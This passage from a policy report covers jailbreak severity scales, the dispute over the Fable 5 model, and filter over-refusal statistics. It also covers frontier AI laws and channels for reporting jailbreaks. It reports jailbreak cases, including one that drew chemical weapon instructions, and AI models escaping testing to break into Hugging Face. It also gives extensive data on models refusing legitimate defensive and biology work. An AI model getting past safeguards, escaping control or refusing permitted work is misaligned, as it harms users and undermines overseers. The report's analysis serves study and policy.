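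The four scores add up to an initial severity level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is.

Otherwise, Anthropic could raise the initial level but not lower it. It could raise the level if, for example, no quick repair is possible or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another unrepaired flaw.

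Because the scale adds the scores, much depends on the first judgement, which is whether the jailbreak gives any capability gain. A jailbreak with a small gain can still get a high total if it is broad, easy and public, while one with no gain gets nothing for those qualities. Kahn (2026) reports that Moussouris found Amazon's technique easy, so it would probably have scored well above zero for ease of weaponisation. That score would count in full if Fable 5 gave even slightly more help than the weaker models, but not at all if Anthropic was right that they gave as much.

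### Log4Shell then and now

Anthropic illustrates the zero rule with Log4Shell, a real software flaw that became public in December 2021. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that many programs used to record their activity, and it let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Suppose someone had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw then. The attacker would have gained a great deal, so the scoring would go on to consider breadth, ease and discoverability, and the jailbreak would receive a serious rating.

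Suppose someone jailbreaks a current model and uses it to find the same flaw. Log4Shell is now famous, and every security scanner detects it. The jailbreak therefore adds no capability and is rated CJS-0. The model did the same thing in both cases, but attackers now have better ways to find the flaw without it.

A jailbreak that could find only Log4Shell would have scored zero for breadth on the scale, even in 2021. But Anthropic allows a higher final rating when a single output is severe enough, such as a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. This partly answers Simon Willison's objection that counting only universal jailbreaks overlooks the damage a narrow one can do.

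A severity rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. Jailbreaks that developers haven't fixed also need to be rated again, though their ratings should usually fall as public tools improve.

If jailbreaks are measured against other models, two companies that release equally dangerous models with weak safeguards can each point to the other and rate their own jailbreaks at zero. Those ratings would hide the reason for a government to require better safeguards from both companies, even if withdrawing only one model might achieve little because attackers could switch to the other.

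### Who does the scoring

A developer that scores its own jailbreaks chooses which models to compare and decides whether an answer would help an attacker. Anthropic's rule against lowering a rating doesn't prevent a developer from initially setting the capability gain at zero. In June, that judgement alone could have decided whether Anthropic kept selling its most valuable product.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a security newsletter, makes this criticism and proposes moving the work to an independent industry body. It suggests OWASP, a nonprofit that is developing its own AI severity scale. The newsletter's writer discloses being a founding member of that project. People from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the NSA are also founding members, so moving the work there would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

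The article's other main criticism is that the draft leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. Scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10, similarly don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. Federal agencies long used these scores to set repair deadlines, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced that approach with one that considers such circumstances.

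CNAS wants the government to score jailbreaks. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on models from many companies. Under this system, people with no stake in Anthropic's sales would have tested its most important claim, that weaker models could do the same. CNAS's four axes largely overlap with Anthropic's, but they include "depth", which measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task the model carries out by itself. Depth matters for hacking because an attack can involve dozens of steps.

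The government wouldn't be a neutral judge either. It was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether "objective national security concerns" had driven the export controls, according to CyberScoop. Publishing the comparison tests, or at least letting several outside groups repeat them, would make it harder for a company or a government to choose the answer it wanted.

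### Why the existing rules didn't settle the case

Several general rules applied to Fable 5 in June, but both sides could claim to have followed them. A presidential order of June 2 set up a voluntary framework for developers to show the government new models before release. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the order explicitly barred mandatory licensing. Anthropic says it told the government about Fable 5 in advance and received explicit approval to release it. Officials still accused Anthropic of failing to honour the order, and they imposed a licence requirement ten days after the president signed it.

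Export law was a poor fit too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, while the order covered foreign nationals from every country. It is also unclear whether answering a user's question counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives the model. None of this law addresses how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts.

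When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic warned in its policy that people would find jailbreaks and explained why it didn't regard one narrow jailbreak as a reason to withdraw the model. But the government had never agreed to that standard, and one official read the warning as an admission that Anthropic had knowingly released an unsafe product.

Amazon's report showed that one technique got Fable 5 to identify software flaws, but Axios reports that Anthropic denied this revealed a flaw in the model's safety systems. Nobody had a severity rule for deciding whether the finding justified a repair, a pause or a recall, and the report couldn't supply one. In a June 18 letter, four Members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick what standards and evidence the department had used and whether it had tested other models in the same way.

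A severity scale might not have led the two sides to agree that Friday, but it would have narrowed their dispute to whether Fable 5 had provided help that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. Testers could have begun to answer that by giving other models the same flaws. Each severity score would still need a corresponding response. For the most severe class of jailbreak, Anthropic has promised to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. CNAS proposes responses ranging from fixing a single jailbreak, to limiting access to users with verified identities, to cutting off public access.

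Kessler told Congress in July that he expected more rules on releasing advanced models. He also said companies now knew the department had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the June 2 order. CEPA, a foreign policy institute, argues that the export controls turned a voluntary review into a required one. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), federal agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for measuring what the most advanced models can do. Such a process could help officials treat companies consistently, but outside researchers couldn't check whether they did.

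## What each approach costs legitimate users

Researchers who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. A rule broad enough to stop someone from growing that pathogen as a weapon will also block some of the researchers' questions. A developer can narrow the rule, but it will still block some questions that either a vaccine researcher or someone making a weapon might ask.

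Fixing specific jailbreaks can also hurt legitimate users, because a filter trained on a jailbreak can block harmless requests that resemble it. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who is refused after asking how to kill a Python thread, which means stopping part of a running program. Anthropic's June 2026 repair to Fable 5 similarly caught more harmless coding requests. These errors can add up if a developer makes many repairs without testing each one on ordinary requests.

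### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Take an invented example. A service receives 1,000,000 requests, and 100 of them are misuse. Its filter catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else. It therefore stops 95 harmful requests and blocks about 5,000 legitimate ones. The share of its blocks that are correct is

95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

The filter makes few errors on either legitimate requests or misuse. But legitimate requests outnumber misuse by about 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate means the filter blocks far more legitimate requests than harmful ones.

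| Situation | Misuse stopped (of 100) | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Tighter threshold: catches 99%, wrongly flags 2% | 99 | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| Looser threshold: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.05% | 80 | 500 | 14% |
| Original filter, riskier users: 100 misuse requests in 10,000 | 95 | 50 | 66% |

The original filter blocks about 53 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stops. Tightening the threshold stops four more harmful requests but blocks another 15,000 legitimate ones, or 3,750 for each additional harmful request stopped. A developer deciding whether to tighten a filter should use this second ratio, because the average doesn't show how many legitimate requests are blocked to stop the last few harmful ones.

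The bottom row applies the same filter to a group in which one request in 100 is misuse, such as accounts that monitoring has already flagged as suspicious. Wrong blocks fall from 5,000 to 50. This optimistically assumes that the developer can find a group responsible for all the misuse, but even a rough way of sorting users would help.

Whether 53 wrong blocks are too many depends on how much each one hinders the user and what the filter prevents. A student who has to look up a chemistry question elsewhere loses a few minutes. Fable 5 users lose less than they would from a flat refusal, because a weaker Claude model answers instead.

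Some users also lose more than others. A filter that blocks 0.5% of all requests may block most of a virologist's requests and none of a novelist's. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two outside measurements of Fable 5 at its launch. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, found that Fable 5 handed off about 8% of the tasks in a general test, mostly science questions, to the weaker model. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

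### Whether the most resistant models refuse more

FORTRESS, a test from Scale AI, measures both kinds of error. Knight and colleagues asked experienced red-teamers to write 500 harmful prompts on weapons, political violence and crime, each paired with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. One pair asks for laboratory protocols for making a nerve agent and aspirin. For each harmful prompt, the red-teamers wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the answer contained usable harmful detail. A model's risk score is the average percentage of "yes" verdicts from a panel of three AI judges. Its over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts it refuses.

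The scores below come from Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds a private set of prompts.

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| o1 | 19.38 | 5.05 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16 |
| GPT-4o | 47.18 | 1.68 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

Among these older models, the ones that resisted attack best usually refused more harmless requests. Across all 26 models with both scores, the rank correlation between risk and over-refusal is about −0.78, where −1 would mean every safer model refused more. But Claude 4 Opus was both safer than Claude 3.5 Haiku and much less likely to refuse a harmless request, so a developer can improve one score without worsening the other.

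The leaderboard lists risk scores for current models (13.43 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 14.24 for Gemini 4 Neon and 15.60 for Claude Fable 5.2) but no over-refusal scores, so it doesn't show how often they refuse harmless requests. Its scoring rules would also favor a heavily filtered model. When a company's filter blocks a harmful prompt, the model gets a risk score of zero for that prompt, but when the filter blocks a harmless prompt, Scale AI doesn't count it as a refusal. A company could therefore block every chemistry question and improve its risk score without worsening its over-refusal score.

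*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the two models that held up in FAR.AI's July 2026 test. Fable 5's filters still blocked nearly all biology at the time, so some of its resistance came from also refusing biologists with legitimate questions. FAR.AI didn't measure how often either model refused harmless requests.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Artificial Analysis Safety Index on December 1, covering 56 models. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers into one score, giving more weight to the refusals. Four of its five component tests are versions of public ones: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal. Artificial Analysis built the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether models still refuse harmful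 requests under common jailbreak techniques. It tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models without safety classifiers, as a motivated attacker would.

Because the index combines the two rates, a model that refuses more harmful requests can get the same score as one that answers more harmless ones, so a hospital choosing a model would want to see the rates separately. The extra weight on refusing harmful requests is also a judgement about how many frustrated users are acceptable to prevent one harmful answer, and a hospital and a weapons inspector might judge that differently.

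The index also deliberately covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, though Artificial Analysis plans to add subtler ones later. The first version is therefore a fair test of whether a model can tell clearly harmful requests from harmless ones, but a poor guide to how it treats a security team whose requests look like an attacker's.

### Defenders who get refused

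Security professionals have complained most loudly about over-blocking, and some data supports them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing off a system's weak points) and 34.3% for malware analysis.

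The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned being on the defending team or taking part in an authorised exercise, against 11.6% of their other requests. Rewording the refused requests to remove those statements lowered the refusal rate on that set of tasks from 21.8% to 13.7%. There is some reason not to trust such claims, since attackers can make them too, but defenders then have no way to prove their innocence within the conversation.

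Campbell and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells safety testing to AI developers. They tested models from 2024 and counted vague, generic answers as refusals, so their figures may not match what a defender would see today.

The best-known recent case comes from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's escaped models broke into in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried leading commercial models, but the safeguards blocked their requests because the records were full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers and finished in hours what would normally take days. In the student competition, the models had refused no requests to analyse logs, so the type of task alone doesn't predict which requests a safeguard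 will block.

Hugging Face wrote that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", but its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further. He told Fortune that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack, and that open models avoid the problem. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, notes that Delangue's business is built around open models and that he has opposed restrictions on them. David Sacks, who had clashed with Anthropic while advising the White House, cited the case as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle.

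Bianco (2026) makes the fullest version of the complaint in *The safety penalty*. David Bianco works for Talos, the security research arm of Cisco, which sells security products. He argues that defenders lose time whenever a model refuses a request, while attackers pick a model that doesn't refuse them. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a less restricted one in reserve.

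FORTRESS supports the point that one company's strictness does little to stop an attacker who can try every model. Knight and colleagues took the most harmful answer that any of their 26 models gave to each prompt, and the combined risk score was 89, compared with about 14 for the strictest model alone.

The argument is weaker for abilities that no open model has yet, because an attacker can't get around a refusal by switching models. Bianco replies that open models have closed most of the gap, which would make refusals less useful and the delays they cause defenders harder to justify. The Hugging Face case is weak evidence of what criminals use, because the intruder was an AI system that OpenAI was testing with its safeguards removed. It shows that defenders can switch models too, though most organisations don't have Hugging Face's expertise in running open ones.

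### Narrowing Fable 5's biology rules

Developers accept that they block legitimate work and argue that some harms are grave enough to justify it. Anthropic says it intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests suggested the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. Building a more precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

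The earlier release therefore came with a restriction that sent some of biologists' harmless requests to a weaker model. That was a reasonable trade if the restriction was temporary, and Anthropic loosened it on August 7, 2026. Staff had rewritten the classifier's list of blocked and allowed content to describe harmless uses in much more detail, taken comments from experts inside and outside the company, and then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer of Fable 5's biology requests went to the weaker model.

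In the invented example, cutting wrong blocks by 85% would reduce them from 5,000 to 750 and raise the share of blocks that were correct from 1.9% to about 11%, provided the filter still caught 95% of the misuse. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't say how many harmful requests get through. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from letting more harmful requests through.

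The change mainly helped doctors, nurses and people asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so it remained unusable for professional biology research. Anthropic planned to vet researchers individually for that work.

The next model, Fable 5.1, brought a similar change for computer security. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, people using its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the security filters. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that lets the model look for software flaws, though not write code to exploit them. The filters still redirected penetration testing, so a bank's consultant was no better off without joining the verification programme. Anthropic also acknowledged that Fable 5.1's filters were more likely to trigger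 than Claude Opus 5's, because a more capable model needed a wider safety margin.

Commercial pressure, like the defenders' complaints, gives developers a reason to loosen safeguards. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. According to *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI also planned to loosen safeguards within weeks for defenders in its Daybreak programme, including for malware analysis, one of the tasks that models most often refused in the student competition.

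### Protection per legitimate request lost

A fair comparison of the two approaches would measure how much extra misuse each one stops for every extra legitimate request it blocks, using the same model and the same traffic. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. FORTRESS compares finished models, whose developers had both written general policies and fixed individual jailbreaks, so its results can't separate the effects of the two.

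The closest evidence for general policies is a comparison of OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o. The risk score of o1 was 28 points lower, and its over-refusal score was only 3 points higher. Knight and colleagues suggest that deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules, may explain why OpenAI's o-series did better. But o1 differs from GPT-4o in other ways, including its ability to reason at length about anything. For case-by-case testing, Peng and colleagues used a few known jailbreaks to repair a filter, and refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. The two studies used different attacks and different harmless prompts, so their results don't show which method offers the better tradeoff between safety and over-refusal.

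Anthropic reported only one side of the tradeoff between preventing misuse and allowing harmless requests for each of its changes to Fable 5. For the June fix, it reported how often the new classifier blocked the jailbreak but not how many more harmless requests the classifier flagged. For the August revision, it reported the drop in blocked requests but not the effect on misuse.

A repair probably affects more legitimate users the more the jailbreak looks like ordinary writing. Suppose the filter in the invented example misses two harmful requests because of one technique. If the technique relies on a strange format that no ordinary user would type, the developer can block it and affect almost no legitimate users. If it looks like a programmer asking for help with a bug, blocking it might raise the rate of wrong flags from 0.5% to 0.6%. The filter would then wrongly flag 1,000 more legitimate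 requests, or 500 for each harmful one stopped. Amazon's technique for getting past Fable 5 was closer to the second kind, since it mostly unlocked routine defensive work. The repair would be easier to justify if hundreds of attackers were copying the technique.

Rewriting a rule is the better choice when the old one was far too broad, as Fable 5's biology rule was at launch. Once the rule is reasonably precise, further rewriting helps less, because a researcher and an attacker would word the remaining disputed requests identically. For those requests, vetting users is likely to save more legitimate work than a better rule or another repair.

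## Whether laws and reporting channels get failures found and fixed

Developers have mostly decided how hard to attack their own safeguards and which failures to repair. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now written general rules for the largest developers. A rule can lead to specific tests by requiring them, or by making a developer publish a plan and penalising it for not following that plan. The three American laws rely mostly on published plans. Of the four, only the EU's code of practice names jailbreaking as something developers should test for.

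### What the rules require

The three state laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and place most duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Because the laws define frontier models only by the amount of computation used in training, they would not cover a dangerous model trained with less.

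| Rules | When they apply | Outside checks | Deadline for reporting incidents | Names jailbreak testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | No audit | 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Framework must describe the use of outside assessors | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Annual independent audit | 72 hours | No |
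| EU code of practice (voluntary) | AI Act duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes |

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) describes earlier versions of the bill that would have required developers to describe their testing procedures in specific detail and to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030. Neither requirement appears in the official summary of the final law.

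The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires each developer's framework to describe in detail how the developer uses third parties to assess its safeguards. A developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the act, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. So if a developer writes that outside red-teamers will attack its biology safeguards before every release, it can't legally skip that testing. But the developer chooses what to write, and the penalties give its lawyers a reason to prefer wording that commits it to very little, such as a promise of outside testing only "where appropriate."

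The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an auditor, who must have no financial interest in the developer and can see unredacted documents. The auditor reports on the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law's framework requirements. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from developers documenting their own risk management to someone else verifying it. The audit requirements do not include attacking the model. An auditor could therefore truthfully report full compliance even if an expert could jailbreak the model in ten minutes, as long as the company had not promised stronger protection in its framework. The audit would be more useful for catching tests that a company promised but skipped or did not finish.

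Incident reporting won't reveal many jailbreaks either. The definition of an incident matters more here than the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). In New York and Illinois, misuse generally has to cause catastrophic harm before a developer must report it. A cyberattack counts towards that only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal who directs a jailbroken model step by step might never trigger a report. None of the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI and FAR.AI found in their tests would have qualified, because the tests harmed nobody.

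### The European code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives developers of the most advanced models one way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which explicitly includes jailbreaking, and to test that robustness. The risks they must assess include biological and chemical weapons and large-scale hacking.

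Signatories must normally also bring in independent evaluators and give them enough time and access. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A developer can skip independent evaluation if the new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. The second exception could apply often, since Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as very small.

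The code also requires a signatory to reassess its framework when its safeguards have become materially less effective. The signatory must update its report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, when its reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable no longer hold. A serious universal jailbreak could meet both conditions. If the risks are no longer acceptable, the developer must strengthen the safeguards and assess the model again, and restrict or withdraw it if necessary. However, the developer initially judges for itself whether the risks are acceptable, and the code sets no deadline for the repair.

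Most of the leading developers have agreed to this. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories. Grok's developer, then called xAI, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand access to a model, require better safeguards, fine developers up to 3% of global turnover, and have a model withdrawn. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office prefers to start with talks and uses these powers only where talks aren't enough.

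FAR.AI tests released models for governments, including the AI Office, according to AI Frontiers. This is at least one sign that the European rules lead to test attacks on real models. The article doesn't report what the tests found or whether any company fixed anything as a result. The AI Office also has few people to follow up. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and they cited UK AISI, which has no regulation to enforce, as the example to follow in recruiting them.

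### Naming a goal or naming a test

A rule that requires a model to be "sufficiently robust" sets a goal and leaves the developer to decide how to reach it. A rule could instead require the model to pass a specific test, such as refusing 95% of a fixed set of 1,000 harmful requests.

A law that sets a safety goal covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, and it lets developers use whichever safeguards work best. But a company and a regulator can disagree about whether the goal has been met, such as whether a model is robust if an expert needs seven hours to find a universal jailbreak. If the law instead names a test, the result shows whether the developer has complied, and anyone can repeat the test on a competitor's model. However, developers will train their systems to pass the test, and its attacks will become outdated. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol using fixed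 attacks, although specialists who adapted their attacks had already found some in GPT-5.6.

A rule can also specify what developers must measure and publish without yet setting a pass mark. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, takes roughly this approach. Its starting point is that there is no agreed method for judging whether these safeguards work, comparing them between companies, or deciding how much stronger they should become as models improve, and it makes seven recommendations.

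The first two would let people compare companies. Developers would test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and report results for each category of biological risk, along with how often the safeguards block harmless requests. They would also report in a standard way how easily testers got past the safeguards and how capable the model was afterwards, because a jailbreak that makes the model worse at chemistry is less dangerous than one that doesn't. Under this standard, when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter, it would have had to publish how many harmful requests got through as well as the drop in blocked requests.

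The third recommendation is to report on each major version of a service, because a company may offer one model with different safeguards to different customers. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model but had different safeguards, so a single safety score for the two would not have described either accurately.

The next two requests concern how safeguards change. Companies often sort models into capability tiers and attach a set of protections to each tier. A model that has barely entered a tier then gets the same protections as one about to leave it, though the more capable model could give an attacker much more help. The report asks developers to specify how protections will increase within a tier and to publish how they reassess their safeguards after a new finding. The second request is the part of a general standard that would most directly support case-by-case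 testing, because a developer would have to explain publicly whether its protections were still adequate after someone discovered a new jailbreak.

The last two recommendations concern scientists. As models become more useful for research, developers would offer vetted researchers fuller access and make up for the looser restrictions with other oversight.

The report describes this as an incomplete roadmap. Current evaluations concentrate on safeguards attached to the model and largely leave out access controls and monitoring after release, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the most important defences. The report sketches a way to evaluate all of these together and combine the results into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. The method of combining them would matter a lot, because if strong monitoring could fully offset a weak filter, a model might receive a high level while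 still giving a dangerous answer on the first request. Requiring a minimum score for each safeguard would avoid this.

The proposal is voluntary, but it could gain some legal force without a new law, because all three state laws require developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate industry-consensus best practices. If most companies began reporting in this way, a company that refused would have to explain why in a document, and it could be penalised for errors in that document. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard could become binding in the same way.

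### Where a researcher can send a jailbreak

The tests required by law are mostly done by people the developer has chosen. Other researchers find jailbreaks too, and they need somewhere to report them. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, writing in AI Frontiers in August 2026, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to do it. They describe these terms:

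| Company and subject | Where a jailbreak goes | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Bounty programme for accepted applicants | No disclosure without consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic, hacking with Fable 5 | Programme open to anyone, unpaid | No secrecy agreement; researchers agree the timing of publication with Anthropic and may tell other affected companies |
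| OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Bounty programme for accepted applicants | Secrecy covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form in the product | No way to describe the method, and no guaranteed response |
| xAI | A safety email address | Bounty programme excludes problems with models |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the xAI address a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, but a company that wanted such reports would surely have answered this one.

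Companies have a good reason for some secrecy. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the developer blocks it, criminals can use it that day. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they object to secrecy that continues after the developer has fixed the flaw, and to terms that don't clearly let a researcher warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, asked them why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. Some capable testers apparently won't sign. One wrote in an online discussion of OpenAI's biology bounty that signing "is a lot to ask".

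Google says it doesn't run a disclosure programme because repairs take long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies that don't respond to reports have another motive. A written record that a company knew about a flaw could help someone sue it for negligence, so its lawyers may prefer to leave the report unanswered. Legal scholars have warned about this incentive since 2024. But their article offers no direct evidence that any company ignored a jailbreak for this reason, and outsiders couldn't tell this motive apart from an overworked safety team.

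Developers also rate the severity of the findings they receive, usually by criteria they don't publish. They have an incentive to rate findings as less severe, since they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers and still finds that they dispute how serious a jailbreak is, set their own timetables for repair, and don't guarantee that they will act. Anthropic's draft severity scale would make the criteria public, but so far it covers only hacking.

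Anthropic's two programmes are useful to compare because the same company wrote both. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the hacking programme because of outside pressure. Anthropic announced it on the day the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, which supports their view. The programmes also cover different subjects. Leaked instructions for a weapon can't be withdrawn, so it makes sense to keep prompts and answers about weapons more secret. That wouldn't justify keeping the existence of a repaired jailbreak secret forever, or failing to inform other companies.

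The EU code has better terms for the outside evaluators whom signatories select after a model's release. A developer can't retaliate against them for testing in good faith, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. Google and xAI have accepted these terms, but the terms don't help researchers whom nobody selected. The code lists bug bounties as one option for monitoring a released model and, separately, as a way to test the security of a developer's public-facing systems, but it doesn't require a bounty for jailbreaks. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes the AI Office's complaint tool, which is for alleged breaches of the law, and a jailbreak isn't necessarily one.

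### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make several changes immediately. Confidentiality rules should cover harmful answers and complete prompts but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Developers should publish their grading criteria, ideally let researchers appeal to an independent expert, and accept reports all year on every serious kind of misuse. They should also share jailbreaks and defences with one another, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can already do under an agreement arranged by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

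In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse to which a researcher would submit a jailbreak once. Specialists would check the model's answers and grade them on a common scale, and the clearinghouse would then notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time. The companies would pay for the rewards and have a limited period to respond before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long each took to fix.

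Most of the benefit of sharing jailbreak reports might come from companies starting repairs sooner. Suppose a jailbreak works on three companies' models and each company needs 10 days to block it. Under a strict secrecy agreement, the researcher tells one company, and the other two discover the problem themselves 100 days later. The models are exposed for 10, 110 and 110 days, or 230 days in total. If all three companies hear about it on the first day, the total falls to 30 days, even though each repair still takes 10. The drawback is that one organisation would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which would be a valuable target for theft.

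The model for reporting AI flaws is the CERT Coordination Center, which has received reports of software flaws since 1988. It brings affected companies together, arranges for the flaws to stay secret while they prepare fixes, and then helps publish the details. In July 2026, academics at six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, free, open-source software that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process. AI Frontiers describes the project as early-stage and voluntary for developers, so researchers can use it to submit reports but it can't require developers to respond.

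### Where the comparison with software fails

An ordinary software flaw is usually in particular lines of code. An engineer rewrites those lines, checks that the attack no longer works, and releases an update. Publishing the details afterwards is fairly safe for anyone who has installed the update.

A jailbreak can rarely be traced to one place in the code, as a software bug can. It exploits behaviour that the model learned across billions of numerical values, and the usual repair is to retrain the model or a filter so that the attack succeeds less often. Variants may still get through. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, modified techniques got past the retrained filter far more often than the originals did. Publishing the original technique after that repair would give attackers a useful starting point. The repair can also block harmless requests, as Anthropic's did in June, whereas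 a correct software patch usually causes users little trouble.

This makes it hard to say when the period of secrecy should end. An AI developer can usually report only that a technique now fails in, for example, 99% of attempts, whereas a software company can announce that a flaw is closed. Someone then has to decide whether that failure rate is high enough. Letting researchers publish a general description while withholding the prompts is a reasonable compromise, but a skilled attacker may not need the prompts.

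When a company updates a model on its own servers, every user gets the fix at once, whereas hospitals and small businesses can leave a software patch uninstalled for years. Developers of open-weight models lack this advantage, so a clearinghouse's warning would help them only with their next model.

### Whether repairs have become faster

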